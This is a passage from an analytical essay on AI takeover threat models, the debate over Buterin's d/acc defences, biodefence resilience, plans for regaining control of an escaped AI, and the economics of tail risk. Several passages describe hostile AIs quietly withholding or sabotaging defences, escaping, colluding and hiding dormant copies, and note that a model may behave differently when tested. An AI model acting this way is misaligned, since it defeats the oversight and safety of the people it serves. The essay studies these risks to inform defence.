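Buterin says the biological defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of them. It must not be able to disable every defence by hacking. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on what governments choose over the next few years.

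Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would have a temporary advantage, but if the same tools were openly available, developers could find flaws before releasing their software. He expects some bugs to survive in unimportant programs and where programmers cannot specify exactly what people want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which deserves little weight because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool.

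A better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a person, cannot write secure code, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario implies. But even if the copies could write secure code, they might not write it for the people they meant to kill.

Buterin wants to counter persuasion with a less uniform media landscape and AI that runs on a person's own device and serves that person's interests. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours as an early example. Each person would have the help of an analyser only slightly less capable than the superintelligent persuader. Universal adoption in a few years would be difficult, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and the staff of key companies.

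In *AI 2027*, this defence is harder than it looks because Agent-5 does not need to overpower anyone's judgement. It gives officials excellent advice and plays down the options that would weaken its position. *AI 2027* says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. An analyser would have to notice what good advice leaves out or plays down, which is harder than spotting a scam.

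### The replies

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage. Other researchers also commented.

Abram Demski doubted that refuting the bioweapon scenario achieved much, since a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can examine. His argument is a good reason not to prepare for only one attack. It is a weaker objection to general protections such as clean air and secure computers, which restrict many attacks, including ones nobody has described. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would also make evidence about particular defences irrelevant, since a sceptic could always appeal to an unknown method.

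Demski's other objection is more damaging. In the scenario, AIs develop all the defensive technology, and the best of them are allied against people. They could fail to produce any defence that would block the takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo said the same of the wearable devices and the loyal analysers, because in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He saw no contradiction in a world where diseases are cured but people are defenceless. He imagined that by then the leading companies' AIs had absorbed or crushed their competitors, so the same few systems produced all the new technology.

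Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, asked whether the AI could withhold defences without giving itself away. OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out the few that mattered, and that people would never agree on what the omissions meant. He compared this to OpenAI, which has not adopted many reforms that outsiders would recommend to limit its power, yet the public has not concluded that it has bad intentions. After Lukas Finnveden pointed out that a company united behind the test would have far more leverage, Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different. The test might therefore work for people who already distrust their AI, but OpenBrain's leaders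 do not distrust theirs.

Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's three conditions could stop a sudden strike from destroying everyone, and that real events would probably be messier than his story. But he thought people would still lose the war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots from American and Chinese factories. He concluded that the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, though it may be acceptable if weaker ones are not.

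Kokotajlo then asked Buterin for a rival scenario of about three to five pages, describing the preparations people could start now, the point where events depart from *AI 2027*, and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective tools before OpenBrain's AIs can undermine them. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* announces a d/acc scenario to 2035 that Buterin contributed to, but that scenario does not branch off from *AI 2027*, so it does not meet Kokotajlo's request.

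### The size of the lead

Much depends on how far ahead the leading AI is. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, because the hostile AI could think of an attack that the aligned one had not prepared for. In the AI 2027 scenario, six months of work by Agent-5's copies amounts to a century of progress from their point of view. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier during the period of fastest progress, but he expected that aligning an AI would set a careful company back by more than three months.

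Davidson thought six months might not matter much, since an AI takeover and the construction of large physical defences would both take years. Research can speed up a hundredfold on existing computers, but the filters and drones still have to be manufactured.

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's personal views, calls a gap of three months or more "very wrong" because staff move between companies, results leak or are published, and spies steal the rest. This supports Buterin's picture of several capable AIs at once. The researcher still expects catastrophe, because fiercer competition leaves less time for safety, and doubts that a superintelligence would need a bioweapon, since it could keep people as something like domesticated animals or use ordinary robots to kill them.

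### Whether any capable AI sides with people

Having several competing companies helps only if at least one of them builds an AI that is both capable and trustworthy. Suppose each of four companies has a 20 per cent chance of aligning its AI. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 20 per cent. Demski worries about something close to the second case, since even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

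Even if every AI were misaligned, they might not cooperate with one another. One commenter suggested that one of three AIs might prefer to help people defeat the other two if it received, say, 80 per cent of all future resources instead of a third. Davidson added that a single defector could expose the rest, and that people can offer contracts under laws they intend to keep, whereas an AI planning a coup has already shown that it breaks laws. Finnveden replied that people were unlikely to offer so much and might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Thane Ruthenis thought that people could not enforce any such bargain, and that an AI would rig any tools it gave them to check its promises.

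AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a race in which three American companies start a month apart. One company's AI, Agent-4, is hostile, but a competitor's, Elara-3, is aligned. Agent-4 escapes, allies itself with the Chinese AI and gains influence over several governments' weapons. The two hostile AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, so they settle for three-quarters of outer space and leave the Earth and the remaining quarter to Elara-3 and the people it serves. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a weaker hostile AI also accepts a share of space.

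The result gives Buterin some support, because the attackers bargain when their odds are poor. But their odds are poor mainly because America has an aligned AI and more computing power, and clean air and secure software contribute little. The scenario's main writer says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He also thinks the bargain could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he chose the peaceful branch partly because it was easier to model. He thinks the hostile AIs would be more willing than people to risk destruction, since they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing.

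### How long defences take to build

Filters and sensors need factories, installers and willing owners. In *AI 2027*, robot factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year. At that speed a country could refit its buildings before mid-2030, but hostile AIs run the factories. If people wait for advanced AI to build their defences, the outcome depends on whether that AI is hostile. Defences that people install earlier, with present technology, do not have this weakness.

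Yudkowsky doubted that people would act early. He asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and noted that even Covid had not led to massive investment in fast defences. Another commenter guessed that fewer than 1 per cent of people would be ready, and that an AI could make preparation unfashionable and keep a list of those who had filters.

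The same equipment could justify its cost against lesser threats. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI experts asked about their greatest fear named a silently spreading pathogen, and they had human attackers in mind. Cleaning the air in buildings would help against such attacks even if a superintelligence could get round it.

### What this means for the risk of extinction

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hostile superintelligence takes the lead. The risk that it causes extinction is then 10 per cent multiplied by the chance that it would attack and the chance that the attack would kill everyone.

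| Assumption about defences | Chance that it attacks | Chance that the attack kills everyone | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are none | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |
| They work and deter, as Buterin hopes | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Hostile AIs build them badly, as Demski fears | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |
| They stop the first strike but people lose the war, as Kokotajlo expects | 90% | 80% | 7.2% |

Someone who gave Buterin a 20 per cent chance of being right and Demski 80 per cent would put the risk at 7.0 per cent, so even a sceptic has some reason to want the defences. Aligning the leading AIs well enough to halve the initial 10 per cent would lower the risk to about 4 per cent. Kokotajlo's case also shows a limit of counting only extinction, which leaves out survivors who are permanently disempowered.

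Premise 2 is therefore close to true if one hostile AI has a long lead and no comparable system helps people. Defences could matter a great deal if rival AIs are close behind and at least one of them is trustworthy. Nobody knows how likely either situation is.

Whether slowing an attack reduces the risk of extinction depends on what happens during the delay. If defences postponed defeat by a year and nothing else changed, extinction would be just as likely. If each extra month brought a 3 per cent chance of a rescue, such as a working shutdown or a trustworthy AI, a year's delay would give humanity about a 31 per cent chance of being saved. Delay can also help the attacker. In *AI 2027* it favours Consensus-1, which controls more robots every month. In the 2026 scenario it favours people, because Elara-3 has more computing power than its enemies and is improving faster.

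Slowing AI development before a hostile superintelligence exists gives people time to prepare while they still control the factories. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology, but he does not think a slowdown would make people safe. His preferred plan would pause AI at about the level of top human experts. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode on the plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments carried it out.

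## Measures aimed at preventing extinction itself

Some resilience measures are designed to help people survive the most extreme catastrophes, such as a pathogen that kills everyone it infects, a sky too dark for crops or an AI that nobody can switch off. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' chain, most of these measures act on g, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, or on e, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. A few countries have parts of them in place, but nobody has tested any of them in the kind of catastrophe they were designed for.

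### Respirators for essential workers

In the RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) asked whether the United States could get through three near-worst-case biological threats, in each of which the pathogen kills everyone it infects. They are not confident that such a pathogen could exist, but a defence that worked against it should also work against milder ones. They aim for a defence that would keep at least half of about 16 million vital workers, such as those who run power, water and food distribution, alive and able to work. Few Americans could feed themselves for long without those services.

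In the first scenario, an airborne virus starts with one infected worker, and cases double every 3.43 days, the estimated rate in China's Hubei province after the lockdown of January 2020. After about 23 doublings, by day 79, the virus has infected 8 million people, or half the vital workers. Patel and colleagues assume that a vaccine reaches everyone 130 days after the first death, an American government target that they call ambitious. That is at least 51 days after half the vital workers have caught the virus.

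Protective equipment could close the gap by slowing the virus, even without stopping it. If the equipment lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 days, the virus would take until about day 130 to infect half the workers. But if an attacker infected 1,000 workers on the first day and cases doubled at the original rate, half would be infected by day 45.

The equipment they favour is the elastomeric half-mask respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. With a protection factor of 100, the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the particles in the surrounding air. Some models also filter the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected worker and a healthy one both wear such a mask, the factors multiply and the exposure falls 10,000-fold. Cleaner air multiplies the protection again, because in their model the dose a worker inhales is proportional to

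1 / (P_in × P_out × λ),

where P_in and P_out are the protection factors for breathing in and out, and λ is the rate at which pathogens leave the air or die in it.

This arithmetic is fragile. If all workers on a shift unmask to eat in the same room for one hour out of eight, exposure over the day falls only about eightfold. Patel and colleagues assume that workers eat outdoors or at home instead. American regulators assign half-masks a protection factor of only 10, a cautious figure meant to hold for nearly all wearers. With a factor of 10 for both breathing in and breathing out, two masks would give a factor of 100.

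Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, recommends the same masks in *The Four Pillars*, an essay from October 2025. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the RAND report, though RAND says its donors have no influence over findings. Snyder-Beattie's plan combines protective equipment, safer buildings, early detection and medical treatments. His team, which designed the plan, thinks it could cut the risk from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him.

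The masks are cheap by the standards of national defence, but few are in stock. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has 27 million vital workers, who would need about 33 million highly protective respirators in the first three months of such a pandemic (plausible range 16 to 65 million). National, military and hospital stockpiles held about 1.5 million, and stocks held by manufacturers, shops and private firms brought the total to 7.1 million.

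The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* prices the respirators at $20 to $40 each, or around $3 a year for each critical employee. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends a first federal purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, which implies $50 each. That purchase would equip fewer than one vital worker in a hundred. At $20 to $50 each, the missing 26 million respirators would cost between $0.5 billion and $1.3 billion. Snyder-Beattie thinks 30 million could be stockpiled by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, but that is under $17 each, below the bottom of his own price range, so his estimate depends on prices falling.

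More encouragingly, Mulhall and colleagues find that keeping respirator factories running would take only about 270,000 respirators, and national stockpiles probably hold more than that. The country could protect the people who make respirators, but most other vital workers would have to wait for theirs.

Workers also have to come to work. An American pandemic plan projects that up to 40 per cent might be absent in an extreme outbreak, whereas Patel and colleagues assume that nobody stays away out of fear or to care for relatives. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12 per cent, largely because people were afraid of infection, although only a small share of the population caught the disease. Snyder-Beattie expects the prospect of certain death to make people wear their masks properly. It could also make them stay at home, though workers with good masks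 have less reason to do so.

### Clean air and early detection

Air cleaning protects people without requiring them to do anything. Buildings can bring in more outside air, filter indoor air, or disinfect it with a vapour or ultraviolet light. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a short wavelength that inactivates microbes but penetrates skin and eyes much less than ordinary germicidal light. Engineers measure all these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. A rate of one removes or inactivates 63 per cent of airborne pathogens in an hour, and the rate of 2.5 that Patel and colleagues recommend for vital workplaces would remove or inactivate about 92 per cent.

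*Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* estimates that mass use of these methods would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68 per cent. This would lower an R of 15 to 4.8, so the epidemic would still grow. If masks or distancing then stopped four-fifths of the remaining transmission, R would fall to just below 1, compared with 3 without clean air. The estimate comes from an early version of the paper that its authors planned to revise.

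The bigger difficulty is time. *Emergency deployment of in-room air filtration systems for pandemic resilience* (Ng, Scott and colleagues, 2025) estimates that protecting critical workplaces worldwide with improvised filters, such as Corsi-Rosenthal boxes (household fans taped to furnace filters), would take about five years, or about one year in developed regions. In the RAND scenario, half the vital workers have caught the virus within 79 days. Air cleaning can therefore change g for a fast pathogen only where people install the equipment before the outbreak.

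Disinfecting vapour might be an exception. Snyder-Beattie writes that American factories already make enough triethylene glycol each year, mainly for processing natural gas, to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously. It seems safe to breathe and effective against airborne pathogens, but he wants more studies of both. American research funding is poorly suited to such studies. According to rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, an advocacy proposal, air filters, far-ultraviolet lamps, glycol vapours and better respirators are not covered by the federal programme for advanced research and development.

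Masks and filters also depend on someone detecting the pathogen and warning people. In RAND's second scenario, an airborne pathogen infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, so hospitals would not notice it. HIV similarly spread for decades before doctors identified it. The proposed solution is metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for any particular microbe. Patel and colleagues propose sequencing 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft toilet waste at ten large airports, and 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

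Snyder-Beattie's target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. He thinks a good first version of a system to do this might cost less than about $100 million a year. If cases double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the alarm would have to come when about 0.1 per cent of people, or 8 million, carried the pathogen. A month is long enough to hand out stockpiled masks, but not to develop a vaccine.

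Even if sequencing detected a new pathogen, officials might not act on it. They would have to close borders and workplaces because of an unfamiliar sequence in people who felt well, and a false alarm would make the next warning easier to ignore. Standard sequencing would also probably miss mirror bacteria, because its enzymes cannot read mirror-image DNA. Snyder-Beattie suggests adding other methods, such as mass spectrometry and electron microscopy.

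Mirror bacteria are also the main example of RAND's third scenario, in which the pathogen grows in soil and dust. Diseases that spread only between people tend to leave survivors, because isolated groups never meet a carrier. A pathogen that lives in the environment could reach those groups too. People would need sealed rooms with filtered air, and full protective suits to go outside.

Snyder-Beattie would spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a guidebook that would let ordinary people convert a building within two weeks to cut the pathogens inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototypes, and list basic open questions. The evidence is therefore weakest for the biological scenario that comes closest to extinction.

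### Refuges

A refuge affects only e. In 2015, the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed that countries build isolated, self-sufficient underground shelters and keep them permanently occupied, because some catastrophes would come without warning. He borrowed the reasoning from engineering, where designers add barriers and safety margins against failures they cannot foresee. Unlike a vaccine, a refuge could protect people from a catastrophe that nobody had imagined.

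Such a refuge might hold hundreds of people. It is unclear how many would be enough to start again, and the closest research is on crews for multi-generation starship journeys. One simulation put the minimum at 98 people, while the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000 to allow for disease and accidents.

Stored food would be a small part of the cost. An adult can live on roughly 220 kilograms of grain a year, so a five-year supply for 500 people would be 550 tonnes and cost less than $200,000. Full self-sufficiency is much harder. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona that had cost about $150 million. The oxygen in its air fell from 21 to about 14 per cent, and the operators had to pump in more.

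Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford, was more sceptical in a paper published the same year. A purpose-built refuge changes the outcome only if a catastrophe kills nearly everyone outside, spares the people inside and leaves a world in which they can rebuild. He thought few scenarios met all these conditions. There are already people in submarines, government bunkers and remote communities, and a new refuge would matter only if all of them died.

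Finland and Switzerland have gone furthest in building shelters. Switzerland has places for its whole population, while Finland, according to its Interior Ministry, has about 4.8 million places for 5.6 million people. Both countries design their shelters to protect against biological and chemical agents as well as bombs. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the two systems could shelter about 0.2 per cent of humanity until the food ran out.

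Islands could protect more people at much lower cost. In 2020, the public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, based on their location, resources and society. Australia (about 27 million people) came first, followed by New Zealand (about 5 million) and Iceland (about 400,000). Even Iceland's population is far above Smith's minimum.

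There is evidence that islands can keep a disease out. In 1918 American Samoa closed itself to infected ships and recorded no deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa, which did not, lost about a fifth of its people. But a quarantine works only if it starts before the first carrier lands, and a pathogen that spread without symptoms could arrive long before anyone thought to close the ports. Modern islands also depend on imports. New Zealand no longer refines its own fuel, so its farms and trucks would struggle if international trade stopped.

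### Food without sunlight

A large nuclear war could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to make harvests fail for years. Climate and crop researchers estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Most of these deaths would occur far from the explosions, so better food supplies could reduce the risk of extinction by this route more than any shelter could.

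AI is relevant to this scenario if it helps start the war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that strict safeguards in command systems prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons at the time. They thought this could change if governments made AI part of the launch decision.

Storing five years of grain for 8.2 billion people, at 220 kilograms each per year, would take 9 billion tonnes, about three years of the world's cereal harvest. At $250 a tonne, it would cost over $2 trillion. The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce studied the alternative of producing food without current sunlight. Mushrooms can grow on dead trees, some bacteria feed on natural gas, and enzymes can turn plant fibre into sugar. In 2015 they compared the calories available from such sources, and how fast production could grow,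 with what the whole population would need for five years. They concluded that the world could feed everyone with careful planning and global cooperation.

The calculation was an order-of-magnitude estimate, and international cooperation may be its weakest assumption. The countries with the most gas and wood would have to feed people elsewhere shortly after a nuclear war. Factories would need to expand before existing stocks ran out, using power and transport that the war might have destroyed. Preparation is cheap compared with storage because it mainly involves research, pilot plants and agreements, but no state has yet acted on this research, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*.

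### Preparing to regain control of AI

In that paper, Ross Gruetzemacher connects food to a different catastrophe, loss of control. He separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and treats the boundary between them as one people can move. Governments need a plan for containing the system in the costly cases. If control cannot be regained, no response can help, so the work has to be done beforehand.

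His first kind of resilience moves cases from impossible to extremely costly. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renews a cryptographic permit. Power stations and grids could keep physical shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass. The reasoning is that people needn't outwit a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get round. It would then have to depend on riskier methods, such as persuading people to help. The measures act mostly on g, since an escaped system that cannot keep robots or electricity running would find it harder to spread its control across the world.

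Gruetzemacher wants experts to draw up a complete list of the conditions that keep recovery possible. The plan could fail if the list missed a single condition or if one country declined to take part. He is unsure which organisation could manage the effort and does not estimate its cost.

The second kind of measure makes a drastic shutdown survivable. The most extreme response on his scale is for governments to cut off power and production across whole regions, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Suppose a shutdown would kill 800 million people, while an escaped AI would kill all 8 billion if left alone. A leader who counted only deaths, and was sure the shutdown would work, should order it if the chance that an AI had escaped exceeded 10 per cent. If stores of food and medicine cut the shutdown's toll to 80 million, the threshold would fall to 1 per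 cent.

A lower threshold also means more false alarms. A leader who shut everything down at a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be wrong 99 times out of 100, and each mistake would kill 80 million people. Preparation therefore also requires good detection, which Gruetzemacher leaves out of his framework. He also warns that a contained AI might have hidden dormant copies of itself on consumer devices, so restoring the network too soon could restart the crisis. A longer shutdown would make food stores more important.

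He recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents that don't involve a hostile AI, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow. Governments and companies could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. The breakers would probably do little against an adversary that knew what triggered them.

Governments are some way from being ready to respond to a loss of control over AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no shared framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and monitoring by developers, although a model may behave differently when it is being tested. They recommend an agreed definition, regular exercises, protection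 for whistleblowers and possibly mandatory reporting. They also caution that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. In 2026, OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record the Medicare access, even though the agent was running on the company's own systems.

Some preparation has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as senior American security officials and recommended a response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Plans and exercises can show officials who has to decide what, but they provide little evidence that the decisions would work.

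### Which routes to extinction these measures change

| Route to extinction | Measures that could lower the risk | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that spreads between people | Respirators, clean air, detection, islands | Empty stockpiles, absent workers, late alarms |
| Pathogen that lives in the environment | Sealed buildings, suits, refuges | Contamination that outlasts the supplies |
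| Nuclear winter | Food without sunlight, islands | Collapse of trade and cooperation |
| Escaped AI that still needs human-run power and networks | Hardware controls, planned shutdowns, food stores | Late detection, countries that don't take part |
| Hostile AI with its own power, robots and factories | None of these, except by preventing it from reaching this stage | The AI can search for survivors |

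The case for these measures is strongest for pandemics that spread from person to person, though even there they probably do more to reduce deaths than to prevent extinction. A disease that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave 8 million people alive. Respirators lower the risk of extinction mainly by keeping power, food and medicine available, so that people who survive the pandemic don't die in a second catastrophe.

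Survivors might also fail to recover. People who left a refuge after five years would need seed, tools and knowledge, and might have to rebuild industry after earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal and metal ores. If they never recovered, humanity would have escaped extinction but not an existential catastrophe. Islands would make recovery easier than refuges would, because they would keep whole societies going, with universities, farms and hospitals. Keeping essential workers healthy everywhere would be better still, since there would be less to rebuild.

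Scale limits what the present proposals could do. Snyder-Beattie's budget of $500 million for American respirators is about $1.50 per resident, and spending the same amount per person worldwide would cost about $12 billion. Rich countries could afford that together, but most of the money would have to go to places that don't make respirators and would be last to receive them in an emergency. A stockpile in one country protects that country's workers, but it helps the rest of humanity only if enough of that country's industry survives to supply others.

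A hostile AI could search for refuges, and a refuge for hundreds of people needs builders, deliveries and a way to release heat, all of which leave traces. Even if the AI ignored the refuge, the people inside would come out into a world it controlled. Factories that produce food without sunlight for a population are also easy targets. Resilience could lower the risk of extinction from a hostile AI only while the AI still depended on electricity, chips and machines that people could withhold. There may never be such a period in gradual disempowerment, and these plans would not stop people from handing over control willingly.

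## How much weight the tail should carry

Respirators, refuges and hardware controls cost money that could go to hospitals or fraud prevention, and the country that buys them may never need them. How much to spend on them depends on whether one accepts premise 4, that the tail should decide strategy and resilience should not lead it. Someone could accept the critics' other three premises and reject this one. It concerns how a government should act on a small probability that nobody can measure, a question economists and political scientists debated long before anyone applied it to AI.

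### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's cost with its expected value, which is calculated in the same way as expected harm. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this expected value can be infinite when nobody knows how heavy the tail is. He called this result the dismal theorem. His main example was climate change, but he listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among comparable dangers.

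The argument runs as follows:

1. Let C be a society's future consumption, with today's level set at 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poorer society. Weitzman values it at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99 per cent.
2. Write the loss as y, where C = e^(−y). The value of an extra unit is then e^(ηy), which grows exponentially with the loss.
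3. If losses follow a bell curve whose spread is known exactly, large losses become improbable faster than e^(ηy) grows, and the sum is finite.
4. In practice, analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives a curve with a heavier tail, in which the probability of a loss falls only as y^(−m). The number m is larger when there are more observations or when the analyst knew more at the start.
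5. However large m is, e^(ηy) eventually grows faster than y^(−m) shrinks, so the sum is infinite.

The table uses η = 2 and m = 10, and leaves out constants that don't affect the result.

| Loss y | Share of consumption left | Relative probability | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 1/148 | 1 in 9.8 million | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1/22,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 485 million | 0.05 |
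| 20 | 1/485 million | 1 in 10 trillion | 235 quadrillion | 23,000 |

The values in the last column shrink until y reaches 5 and then grow without limit, so an analyst who stopped at 5 might wrongly think it safe to ignore larger losses.

Nobody could live on a 22,000th of today's consumption, so Weitzman set a floor below which everyone dies. The floor makes the sum finite, but its level depends on how much people would pay to lower the chance of reaching it. For individuals, he took the value of a life to be about 100 times a year's consumption, which means that a person would give up roughly 1 per cent of a year's consumption to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death. The equivalent figure for a whole civilisation should be higher, but nobody can measure how much higher. A society should pay 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of destruction if the figure is 1,000,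 and 33 per cent if it is 100.

Weitzman did not claim to know what governments should do about this. He asked whether his principle, taken too literally, would "freeze all progress", and how to compare the tail of climate change with the tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind the theorem than to its particulars.

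### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale climate economist, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but thought its assumptions very strong. His discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the problem with earthquakes. Suppose that planning for the worst earthquake in a century means building at least 100 metres from a fault. If the safe distance barely changes when planners consider rarer earthquakes, they can stop considering still rarer ones. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy, which is the situation the dismal theorem describes.

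Weitzman's dismal theorem assumes that the loss from zero consumption is infinite. Nordhaus objected that a society would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Weitzman's floor on consumption avoids the infinite payment, but its size still depends on where he sets the floor.

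The other assumption is that large falls in consumption have a heavy enough tail. To test it, Nordhaus examined economic output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50 per cent within ten years made up about 1.1 per cent of his observations. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 for all falls above 15 per cent, and 2.3 for the 30 largest falls in a related sample. Taking 3 as a typical exponent, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which he thought higher than people's behaviour suggests.

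That threshold is probably too high. Nordhaus used the tail exponent in a formula that needs the tail exponent minus one. With this corrected, the theorem applies when η is at least 3 for an exponent of 3, and at least 2.3 for an exponent of 2.3. Weitzman used an η of 2, which is within the margin of error of 2.3. National disasters are also a doubtful guide to a global one, because a country that collapses can still trade with others and receive aid.

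Nordhaus also objected that the theorem does not include any policies, and this objection matters more for AI. If no measure could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence. The tail should likewise affect the choice of strategy only as far as a strategy can make catastrophe less likely. The size of the tail is a reason to buy air filters if clean air makes an extreme pandemic less likely, and a reason for prevention if the only way to avoid a hostile superintelligence is not to build one.

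Expected deaths from AI can't exceed the size of the population, but they could still depend almost entirely on events that nobody has observed. Weitzman worried less about other dangers when people knew more about them. Astronomers can track asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth. He was less worried about genetically modified crops than about climate change, partly because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. There is no such record for AI more capable than people, so by his reasoning its tail deserves a lot of weight.

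### Repeated risks of ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues made a simpler argument in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. They call a loss "ruin" if it is irreversible and affects the whole system, and argue that a small chance of ruin becomes near certain if people keep taking it. If the chance is r a year, the probability of surviving t years is

(1 − r)^t.

If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. Benefits gained before extinction cannot make up for it, because nobody is left to enjoy them. Taleb and colleagues would apply this argument only to harms that can spread through a whole system. They did not apply it to small-scale nuclear power, because even a serious accident would stay fairly local. By the same test, the argument would cover an engineered pandemic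 or an AI beyond anyone's control, but not AI-assisted fraud.

The calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 87 per cent. A temporary risk would therefore be much less alarming than a permanent one of the same initial size.

A more serious objection is that the argument would rule out too much. Almost any new technology might have some tiny chance of causing ruin, and so might refusing it. A society that rejected AI could lack a drug it needed in the next pandemic. If both options carry a risk of ruin, the argument gives no reason to prefer either without a comparison of the probabilities. It does explain why a difference that looks negligible in one year may matter over centuries.

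It also doesn't favour prevention over resilience. Halving a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 37 to 61 per cent, whether catastrophes became rarer or easier to survive.

### Rules that overlook rare harms

*Algorithmic Black Swans*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2023), argued that governments were giving the tail too little weight. The European Union's proposed AI Act and the White House's AI Bill of Rights dealt mainly with immediate problems such as bias and privacy. Kolt was more concerned about harms to society as a whole, such as automated systems that subtly change the values of millions of people or influence elections. He also mentioned drug-discovery software that designed chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, in less than six hours.

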